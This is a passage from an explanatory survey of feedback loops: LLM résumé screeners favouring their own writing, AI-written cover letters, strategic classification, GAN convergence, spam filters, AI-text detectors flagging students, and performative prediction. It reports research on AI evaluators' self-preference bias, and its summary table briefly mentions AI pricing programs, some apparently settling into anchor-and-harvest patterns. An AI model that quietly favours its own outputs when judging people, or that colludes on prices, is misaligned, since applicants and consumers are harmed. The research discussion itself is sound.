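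Both summaries described the same person, but one could be better written, so Xu and colleagues controlled statistically for length, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Among the larger models, the remaining bias ranged from 67% to 82%. This bias is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. GPT-4o's 82% means that, with measured quality equal, it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

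Unmeasured differences in quality could explain some of this gap. But in a smaller test with human judges, three models preferred their own summaries even when the judges thought the human versions were better. The bias also persisted when the models polished the original summaries instead of writing new ones.

The models' preferences were weaker and less consistent when they compared their own text with another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the bias against human writing may therefore come from a preference for the style that language models share, and only part of it from self-preference.

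To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator then chose four of the ten résumés. Averaged across three evaluators, résumés with the evaluator's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting showed some of the largest gaps.

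An applicant's best response is to use the same model as the employer. If every applicant did this, the advantage would disappear, since ten equally good applicants for four places would each still have a 40% chance. In practice, applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, and some can't afford it.

### When every applicant uses AI

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) compared only applications written by models. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for the same 500 pairings of a candidate and a job. Nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. The other two were small models that an applicant could run on a laptop for free.

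When evaluators read only the letter, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above average and those of the laptop model Llama-3.1-8B 0.53 points below. When they could also read the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points higher when it also had the CV, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

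Small differences in score can still change who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank 50 candidates for a job by CV alone, then added cover letters. When all candidates used the same model to write their letters, about two of the top 25 fell out of the top half. In the worst case, the top 25 candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the bottom 25 used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this pushed out 1.8 more of the top 25 than when everyone used Llama-3.1-8B, roughly doubling the number.

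The researchers assigned candidates to jobs by text similarity, whereas real applicants choose jobs that suit them. They also didn't ask human recruiters who the strongest candidates were. The experiment provides better evidence that the choice of writing tool matters than it does about how many people lose interviews because of it.

When evaluators had only the letter, they rewarded its similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature. That similarity may partly reflect real suitability, since a strong candidate has more relevant experience to mention. But it is also close to the tailoring that employers on Freelancer.com had learned to discount. Those employers adjusted within months, whereas a screening model with fixed weights and instructions will keep rewarding tailoring until somebody changes it.

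### The cost of guarding against gaming

Employers can also try to anticipate gaming when they set their rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a leader-follower game. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant can then change the features that the rule uses. Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features, while Contestant wants acceptance at the lowest cost. For example, the number of books in a home predicts success at school, but if schools selected pupils by it, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

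Jury usually does best with a stricter rule that allows for the expected gaming, although finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. A job is again worth 2, and AI can add points to an application at a cost of 0.1 each, so applicants will add up to 20 points if that gets them the job. The table shows what happens when the employer accepts everyone above a published cutoff.

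| Cutoff | Applicants judged correctly | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0 |
| 60 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 70 | 100% | 0.4 |

At a cutoff of 50, everyone with a true score of at least 30 gets in. At 70, only qualified applicants can afford to reach the cutoff, but those with true scores between 50 and 70 must now pay for polish to get a job they already deserved. Raising the cutoff changes who pays for polish, but a fifth of all applicants still pay, and they still spend 1 on average.

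*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average effort a qualified person must make to be accepted. It proves that if looking better qualified always takes more effort, an institution can't gain accuracy from a stricter rule without increasing this burden. Of the rules an institution would sensibly choose, the most accurate imposes the heaviest burden.

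The burden can also fall unequally. If each extra point costs applicants with poorer software 0.2, they can add at most ten points. At a cutoff of 70, qualified applicants in this group with true scores between 50 and 60 no longer get the job. Milli and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, making the rule more accurate widens the gap in burden between groups. An institution could choose to accept some gaming to reduce the burden on qualified people, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method for controlling this trade-off.

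### Work samples and limits on applications

A supervised work sample can again show employers which applicants are able, provided AI can't do the work. In the example of ten applicants, a trial that costs each able applicant 1 and each of the others 3 would bring back the original outcome, including the total of 5 that able applicants spend to prove their ability.

*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models a recruiter who sees each applicant's résumé and test result. Applicants who understand the subject always pass the test, and others sometimes pass by luck. If half the applicants understand the subject and 80% of the others fail, a pass raises the probability that an applicant understands it from 50% to 83%, compared with 100% if nobody could pass by luck.

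In Vaccari's model, an employer can learn less after expanding its trials if the AI company responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

When the number of applications is limited, applying for one job means giving up the chance to apply for another, and AI can't remove that tradeoff. Suppose a designer and a programmer can each apply for only one job, and a short trial would probably expose anyone in the wrong field. Each will apply in their own field, so the employer can infer something about fit from the application. But a limit does little to separate good programmers from bad ones, since both will apply for programming jobs.

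Freelancer.com already limited how many bids members could make when tailoring applications lost much of its value. Cui and colleagues report that free members could make 6 bids a month and paying members 50 or 100, and that the 100-bid plan included the AI writing tool. Between the two periods Galdin and Silbert studied, the number of workers applying rose by 46%, applications per worker rose by 23% and the number of jobs fell by 17%. A stricter limit could have reduced applications per worker, but the number of workers rose more.

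### Changing the evaluator

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce evaluators' bias towards their own text. One was to instruct the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was to combine its vote with those of two small models that had little or no such bias.

| Bias towards own text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
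| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote looks more effective, but random votes would also reduce the bias. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to about 41%. The bias figures don't show whether the panel still picks the better résumés, so an employer would need to check that separately.

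Switching to a different model isn't a reliable remedy either. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the choice of writer affected Gemini 3.5 Flash more than any other evaluator when it had only letters, but less than any other when it also had CVs. Employers therefore need to test a model on the same kinds of documents it will screen.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) mentions a proposal for candidates to submit both their original résumé and a version rewritten by a language model. This could reduce the disadvantage of people without good writing tools, but it wouldn't restore the information employers used to get from the effort candidates put into their applications.

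Employers might do better to stop asking most applicants for letters. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study applicants whose skill at polishing an application is unrelated to their ability. They prove that as this skill varies more among people with similar records, the rule that is best for employers and applicants together gets closer to hiring on the record alone. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI helps weaker applicants most, although Cui and colleagues found the most improvement among workers who had tailored their letters least before the tool arrived.

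Hiring on the record alone would shut out many newcomers. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with the strongest records without a report and letting some of the others qualify by writing a demanding one. When applicants' skill at polishing reports varies widely, this captures nearly all the remaining benefit of written reports while sparing the strongest candidates from writing them.

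An employer has little reason of its own to make this change, because applicants pay for the letters. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, an employer hires the same people it would have chosen from their records, while the successful applicants spend almost the full value of the job on their reports.

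## Generators and detectors trained against each other

Designers sometimes set two programs against each other on purpose. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network, the generator, imitates real data such as photographs, and a second tries to tell the imitations from the originals. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two to counterfeiters and the police. They chose opposed metrics so that, at equilibrium, the generator's output would match the real data, which is what the designer wants.

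### Why the detector ends up guessing

The detector, which researchers call the discriminator, gives each item a number D, its estimate of the probability that the item is real. A single score measures how well it does:

V = average of log D over real items + average of log(1 − D) over generated items.

Training adjusts the detector to raise V and the generator to lower it. A detector that gives every real item 0.9 and every fake 0.1 scores 2 log 0.9 ≈ −0.21. One that gives every item 0.5 scores 2 log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.39.

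The detector's best response to a given generator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) is how common item x is in the real data and p_g(x) is how common it is in the generator's output. Suppose the real pictures are half cats and half dogs. The generator draws both perfectly, but 80% of its pictures are cats. The best detector then gives a cat 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.38 and a dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71, and V is −1.28. The generator can lower V by drawing more dogs. Once its output is half dogs, the detector can do no better than 0.5 for every picture, and V is −1.39.

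Goodfellow and colleagues prove that −log 4 is the lowest score a generator can reach against the best detector, and that it reaches it only by matching the data exactly. At that point, which is a Nash equilibrium, the detector does no better than chance, and the designer can discard it and keep the generator.

They also prove that training reaches this equilibrium if the detector finds its best response at every stage and the generator's mix of outputs shifts in small enough steps. But the proof assumes that training adjusts this mix directly, whereas real training adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't apply in practice.

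### Circling the equilibrium

A much simpler game shows how training can miss its target. One program controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each program takes a small step in the direction that improves its own score, with a step size of 0.1:

- new x = x − 0.1y
- new y = y + 0.1x

From x = 1 and y = 0, the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). It is going round the equilibrium instead of towards it. The squared distance from the equilibrium after each round is

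(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

so every round multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 rounds, the pair is about 1.64 times as far away as when it started. A smaller step only slows the drift. With a step of 0.1, each full circuit takes 63 rounds and ends 37% further out. With a step of 0.01, it takes 628 rounds and ends 3% further out.

Damping can reverse the drift. Suppose each program's metric also includes a penalty that pulls its own number towards zero with a strength of 0.5. The updates become 0.95x − 0.1y and 0.95y + 0.1x, and the distance shrinks by about 4.5% a round. After 100 rounds, 1% of it is left.

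In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) found the same behaviour in a GAN with two parameters. All the real data sit at zero. The generator produces a single number, and the detector scores it using a straight line through zero. If the number is above zero, the detector tilts the line to favour lower numbers, and the generator lowers its number in response. The line is steepest when the number reaches zero, so the generator overshoots and the detector has to tilt the line the other way.

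When both networks update at once near the equilibrium, their distance from it grows each round by a factor of √(1 + h²s²), where h is the step size and s depends on the scoring formula. With h = 0.1 and s = 1, the factor is √1.01, the same as in the simpler game. If the networks take turns updating, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance and never reach it.

Mescheder and colleagues recommend a gradient penalty, which discourages the detector from responding steeply to small changes in the data. Once the generator's output is right, the penalty flattens the detector's line, so the detector stops pushing the generator. The penalty only needs to apply to one side. In the xy game, penalising y alone shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 2% a round on average. For larger GANs, they prove that training with this penalty converges if the steps are small and both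 networks start close enough to the equilibrium.

### Mode collapse

Training can also fail through mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of output. In the example of cats and dogs, the detector gave dogs 0.71 and cats 0.38. If the generator trains for a long time against that fixed detector, it does best by drawing only dogs. The detector then learns to score dogs lower, the generator switches to drawing only cats, and the cycle continues. In their original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues advised against training the generator too much without updating the detector, to avoid collapse. When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on large image collections, the generators soon collapsed without a penalty, but training was stable with it.

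However, stable training doesn't guarantee variety. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested small networks on images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds. They varied where the penalty applied and whether the detector judged each image alone or compared each fake with a real one.

| Detector's method | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
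|---|---|---|
| Judges each image alone | Training diverged | 693 kinds out of 1,000 |
| Compares fakes with real images | Training diverged | All 1,000 kinds |

Mescheder and colleagues had proved that the penalty on real images is enough to keep training stable near the equilibrium. Early in training, however, the fakes look nothing like real images, so this penalty does little to restrain the detector's response to them. Adding a penalty on generated images made training stable, but with the usual detector the generator still left out 307 kinds of image. Huang and colleagues explain that the generator can succeed against such a detector by moving all its fakes just past a single dividing line. Comparing each fake with a real image removes that shortcut.

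### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

GANs lost ground to diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to unstable training and difficulty in scaling up. Interest has revived because a GAN makes an image in a single pass through its network, which takes much less computation.

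Researchers usually score image generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. On a standard test with 1,000 image categories, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) reached 2.18 in a single pass in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, and Lin and colleagues reached 1.94. The best diffusion model in Hyun and colleagues' comparison scored 1.35, but it runs its network 500 times for each image. Hyun and colleagues caution that FID can improve more than the images do if the detector builds on a network already trained on the same image collection.

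Both teams still had to keep training stable. Hyun and colleagues found that enlarging the networks often made training diverge, because the same learning rate produces bigger changes in a wider network, so they halve the learning rate when the width doubles. Lin and colleagues attribute other instability to the usual objective, which doesn't specify which noise should become which image, so the generator can keep drifting between equally good solutions. They add a term that favours the solution closest to the original noise. Both teams also use gradient penalties.

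Adversarial training is now often a finishing stage for models first trained in another way. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) reports that adding a detector after normal training improved most scores for two image models. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a similar stage to turn a pre-trained audio model into a one-step generator, and *One-Forcing* (2026) describes several uses in video. These generators start much closer to the real data than an untrained one, which may make convergence easier, although the detector still has to learn its task. The generators can still lose variety, a problem known as mode collapse, which *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls "the central concern with adversarial training".

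### Spam filters and honest senders

A detector's mistakes during GAN training harm nobody outside the training, but an honest sender can lose a reply or a customer when a spam filter makes a mistake. Spam filters and spammers also never stop adjusting to each other.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models email filtering as a leader-follower game, much like the one between employers and applicants. The email provider moves first by choosing a filter that scores each message. Senders, who can probe the filter, change a message when the lower risk of being blocked is worth the effort. The provider therefore chooses the filter that will work best on the altered messages, rather than the one that best fits past email.

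A spammer wants profit, while a provider wants to catch spam without blocking honest mail, so their goals aren't exactly opposed as they are for the networks in a GAN. Designing a filter for an enemy whose only aim is to harm the provider would therefore be too pessimistic. The model treats honest senders and spammers as one combined follower, since both lose when the filter blocks them. But honest messages already tend to get low scores, so their senders have little reason to adapt. With the smallest penalty for changing messages that Brückner and Scheffer tried, the model predicted about 32 word changes per spam message and three per honest one.

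Researchers tested several filters on four email collections, training on the oldest messages and testing on later ones. The best leader-follower filters beat standard filters that don't account for adaptation on the three collections spanning several years. Most methods performed similarly on the fourth, which spanned only about three months. Across all the test periods, one leader-follower filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. It had 16 wins and 14 losses against an earlier model in which both sides move at once, so the order of moves seems to matter less than accounting for the other side's response at all.

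The spammers in these collections were responding to the filters of their time, not to the ones in the experiment. The test therefore shows that a filter can anticipate changes in spam, but not where the loop would settle if providers adopted such a filter. Training also gave every error equal weight, although Brückner and Scheffer note that blocking legitimate mail can be far more serious for a provider than letting spam through.

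Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate messages and a million spam messages a day. It mistakenly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate messages and catches 98% of the spam. A stricter threshold would block 0.5% of the legitimate messages and catch 99% of the spam.

| | Honest messages lost | Spam delivered | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
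| Stricter threshold after spammers adapt | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

If the provider's metric is total errors, the stricter threshold looks like an improvement, even though honest senders lose 4,000 more messages a day. If spammers then adapt until the filter again catches only 98% of spam, recipients get as much spam as before, but honest senders still lose the extra 4,000 messages. The provider may be unable to go back. If the original threshold would now catch only 96% of the spam, returning to it would mean 41,000 errors instead of 25,000. Honest senders then keep losing messages because of the contest, much as qualified applicants lose out when an employer raises its cutoff to allow for polish.

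### Students flagged by text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and many universities have used them to check students' work. Such a detector would be useless at the equilibrium a GAN's designer wants, where generated samples have the same distribution as real ones. If generated essays matched human ones in this way, any threshold that caught 80% of the generated essays would also flag 80% of the human ones.

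Current detectors do much better than that on some texts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They also had a Gemini model rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, to simulate the editing help that some universities allow.

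| Abstracts flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Chemistry originals, 2023–25 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Theology originals, 2023–25 | 26.6% | 15.2% |
| AI-edited versions, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI-edited versions, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |

The first row is the only clean measure of false alarms, because nobody could have used a modern language model to write those abstracts. Neither detector flagged any of the 306, but with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be correct, since some authors probably used AI.

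Karr and colleagues link the higher rates in theology and political science to long words and academic vocabulary. But the detectors flagged none of the older abstracts in those fields, so their traditional style can't be the whole explanation. Scholars in those fields may now use AI more, or their own writing may have changed.

The results for edited abstracts suggest a different kind of harm, in which a student who does the thinking and gets permitted help with the wording can be flagged just like one who submits a generated essay. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on the university's rules, which the detector doesn't take into account. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 helped little, reducing the share of recent edited abstracts it flagged from 85.1% to 79.8%. However, the study used published abstracts and let the Gemini model do more than correct grammar, so the rates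 could be quite different for student essays with lighter editing.

*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) and *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) both cite a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. The test is good evidence that detectors can fail one group badly, but its age makes it a poor guide to how often current detectors do.

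Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when a university checks everything. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes a memo from Washington State University, which cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. In one term, the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 1%, the university estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500. The memo also reports that, of the actual AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025, a third ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but all of them went through a hearing on insufficient evidence.

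How far a teacher can trust a flag also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 essays in 1,000 are generated, it flags 80 of them and nine human ones, so about a tenth of the flags are wrong. If only ten are generated, it flags eight of them and about ten human ones, so more than half the flags are wrong. If a detector deters students from cheating, its flags could therefore become less reliable.

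AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports a wider move away from detection software. Yale's teaching centre doesn't endorse it, and Vanderbilt switched off its detector in 2023. Removing a detector protects honest students from false flags, but it doesn't make a take-home essay better evidence of what a student knows. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, cites November 2026 research by England's higher-education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

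Goldbach recommends assessing how students develop and defend their work. Karr and colleagues would count a detector's score only alongside the student's drafts, revision histories, explanation and any disclosed AI use. Such checks take more staff time than running a detector, but they give an honest student a way to answer an accusation.

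## When a loop settles, cycles or runs away

A GAN's two networks tend to circle their equilibrium unless a penalty damps the cycling. Some of the other loops settle without one, and some have no equilibrium.

| Loop | Comes to rest | Keeps moving, or starts again |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds and creators | Posting rates, in a model with one equilibrium | Creators competing for one prize with clickbait |
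| Recommenders and users | A platform's belief about a user with a fixed clicking rule | Users who change their rule when the algorithm changes |
| AI search and websites | Simulated site profiles, very nearly, after 60 days | Publishers under winner-takes-all exposure |
| Pricing programs | Four copies of Claude, in 19 runs out of 20 | Four copies of GPT; anchor-and-harvest pairs; the booksellers |
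| Billing and claims review | The escalation game, once both sides have bought software | Some recorded diagnoses, which rose until at least late 2025 |
| Job applications | The signalling model, once everyone writes letters | Freelancer.com, where tailoring had lost part of its value by 2024 |
| Generators and detectors | GANs with a suitable penalty | GANs without one; spam filters and spammers |

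Whether a loop settles, cycles or runs away depends largely on how strongly each side responds to the other. The loudspeaker street settled because each round of responses shrank an error, while the booksellers' rules enlarged one.

Abrupt responses can also keep a loop from settling. Two websites competing for exposure settle if the search engine divides it in proportion to their effort, but not if a tiny lead wins all of it. Undercutting on price is just as abrupt, but it stops when the price reaches cost.

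The direction of the responses also matters. If an increase on either side leads to an increase on the other, the loop climbs until it settles, hits a limit or runs away. If the two sides respond in opposite directions, as the tax inspector and the filer do, the loop tends to cycle.

### A model that changes its own data

The simplest loop has one learner. In performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, using a model changes the data its owner later retrains it on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quick road, which then jams.

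Let θ be the model's setting, and let the loss measure how badly it does on the data, so that lower is better. Retraining picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous θ produced. The 2020 theorem uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε,** is the furthest the data can shift when θ changes by 1.
- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.
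- **Smoothness, β,** is the most that the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data change by 1.

Retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

ε < γ/β.

If θ changes by 1, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio, ρ, is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point.

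Suppose a music service chooses how heavily to promote a genre, θ, and z measures a listener's appetite for it. Promotion changes listeners' tastes, so the mean of z is 1 + eθ and the sensitivity is |e|. The loss is −zθ + θ²/2. Its slope in θ is θ − z, so γ and β are both 1. Each retraining sets θ to the latest mean of z.

| Round | e = 0.25 | e = 1.2 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
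| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 3.64 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 5.37 | 0 |
| Long run | 4/3 | Grows without limit | Alternates forever |

With e at 0.25, the service settles at θ = 4/3, where its loss is −0.889. It would do better at θ = 2, where the loss is −1, but retraining would move it away. At θ = 2 the mean appetite is 1.5, and on those data θ = 1.5 appears to lower the loss to −1.125. Once the service switches, appetite falls to 1.375 and the loss is actually −0.9375. Further retraining takes it back to 4/3.

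The setting with the lowest loss on the data it produces is performatively optimal. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, compare this optimum to the choice of a leader who anticipates the response, and a stable point to a Nash equilibrium. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The service can retrain once and see whether θ changes, but to confirm an optimum, it has to consider how listeners would respond to every other setting.

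With e at 1.2, the loss improves in every round, so the service can't detect the runaway from its own figures. A penalty on large settings can stop it. For example, adding 0.25θ² to the loss changes the update to (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5. Each round then multiplies the setting's distance from its fixed point by 0.8, and the setting settles at about 3.3.

Hardt (2026) proves a general version in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* for models that minimise squared error. If the outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the prediction, retraining with a penalty of strength δ settles whenever the size of that multiple is below 1 + δ. For example, a video service that predicts watch time also increases it by promoting videos with high predictions. Hardt shows that the service's predictions can still become proportional to quality, even if promotion affects watch time far more than quality does.

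This depends on promotion having the same effect on every video. Suppose δ is 4, and videos A and B have qualities of 2 and 1. If the feedback multiple is 4 for both, the predictions settle at 2 and 1, in the right order. If the multiple is 0 for A and 4 for B, they settle at 0.4 and 1, and the worse video ranks first. Anagnostides and colleagues add that a heavy penalty can eliminate desirable equilibria.

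### Several learners at once

Navigation apps share the same roads, and universities receive applications from the same students. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), each learner's data depend on every learner's model. If each learner's loss depends directly only on its own setting, retraining converges to a single stable point when

Σ(εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)² < 1.

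Each learner adds the square of its ratio to the sum, so the condition gets harder to meet as more learners join. Three learners with ratios of 0.5 satisfy it, with a sum of 0.75, but a fourth with the same ratio brings the sum to 1.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a loop is unstable. The two loudspeakers pass it, since 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. If A's slope were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the sum would be 1.13 and they would fail, but they would still settle because the product of the two slopes would be only 0.56.

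Narang and colleagues also distinguish a stable point, where each learner has the best model for its current data, from a Nash equilibrium, where no learner could do better by changing its model, even accounting for how that change would alter the data. The two usually differ, but they coincide for the loudspeakers because each shop's conditions depend only on the other's volume.

Suppose two music services promote the same genre and each has the loss from the earlier example. If promotion creates fans for both, let the mean appetite at each service be 1 + 0.25 × its own promotion + 0.25 × its rival's. If they compete for the same fans, let it be 1 + 0.25 × its own promotion − 0.25 × its rival's.

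| | Promotion at the stable point | Loss | Promotion at the Nash equilibrium | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fans | 2 | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Contested fans | 1 | −0.5 | 1.33 | −0.44 |

With shared fans, a service that moved alone from 2 to 3 would lower its loss from −2 to −2.25, so the stable point is not a Nash equilibrium. Better foresight helps both services here, but when they compete for the same fans, it leads both to promote too much and do worse than if they simply retrained. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of equilibrium generally compare with the best outcome for all the learners together.

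### From convergence to chaos

A loop can also stay within limits without settling into a repeating pattern. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022), several learners predict the same outcome, and their predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction, much as a forecast of light traffic can draw more drivers onto a road. Each learner divides a total weight of 1 among features of the data. After every round, it shifts weight towards the features where more weight would have reduced its error.

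With two features and learners that start alike, the weight p on the first feature changes by the rule

new p = p / (p + (1 − p)exp(u(p − v))),

where exp is the exponential function, v is the stable point and u sets how sharply the learners react. In the simulations, v is 0.7 and u = 20η(1 + L). Here η is the learning rate, and L is the learners' combined influence on the outcome. The table applies the rule with L at 14.

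| Round | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Near the stable point, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21u. At the lower learning rate this factor is 0.37, so the error dies out. At the higher rate it is −2.15, so each correction overshoots by more than the original error. Giving each learner a small learning rate is not enough if the number of learners keeps growing. With η at 0.01 and an influence of 1 each, 46 learners would return to the stable point after a small disturbance, but 47 would not.

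Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rate, learning becomes chaotic when the learners' combined influence is large enough. Any two paths from an infinite set of starting points then repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. The proof covers two features and learners that share a learning rate, and it applies even to a single very influential learner. In this model the stable point also has the lowest total loss, so the learners keep missing an outcome that would suit them all. Piliouras and Yu suggest that a market could become chaotic as more hedge funds trade on their own forecasts, but they don't test this on market data.

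### Averages that are stable when rounds are not

The 2020 theorem assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in the data. Many decisions break this assumption because they depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Their real chance of graduating therefore jumps at that threshold.

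In a simplified version, a student whose predicted chance of graduating is 1/2 or less gets help and graduates, while a student with a higher prediction gets no help and drops out. The department gives everyone the same prediction, and its loss is the squared error. No prediction is stable, so if the department retrains on the latest year alone, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and are always wrong.

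If the department retrains on all past years instead, its predictions go 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and approach 1/2. Outcomes still alternate between graduation and dropping out, but no single prediction fits the whole record much better than the ones the department used. The average loss falls from 1 towards 1/4.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for no-regret learning. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm makes average regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever data arrive. If the learner then picks at random from all the models it used, that mixture is performatively stable to within the average regret. In the school example, this limits the average gap to at most 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

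The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because a no-regret guarantee holds even when the data depend on the learner's earlier choices. It requires bounded losses and an algorithm with low regret. Retraining on the latest year alone doesn't qualify, since a constant prediction of 1/2 would have done much better. People must also respond to the particular model in use rather than to the mixture.

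The result extends to several learners if each has low regret, and to data that depend on the whole history of models. But the comparison is only with a single fixed model, so a plan that changes over time might do better. The rounds may also never settle.

Stable mixtures can also be poor outcomes. Farina and Perdomo note that in some worst cases, stable solutions have the highest possible loss. The loss may also omit what matters to people. If the school department kept predicting 1/2 instead of retraining, its loss would again be 1/4, but every student, rather than about half, would get help and graduate.

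A learner may have to change models many times to achieve low regret. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a learner must try on real people before it finds a stable mixture. The guarantee weakens when an agent takes a series of actions in an environment that responds to its policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that local stability is always achievable in that setting, but that even mixtures can fail to reach global stability.

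### Stable points that are hard to find

Finding a single stable model may be hard whatever retraining method the learner uses. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally efficient method for finding one.

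The result holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the model. The required precision determines how far above 1 the ratio ρ must be. For an allowed error of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. When ρ is closer to 1, some efficient methods outperform plain retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only by retraining can need exponentially many attempts.

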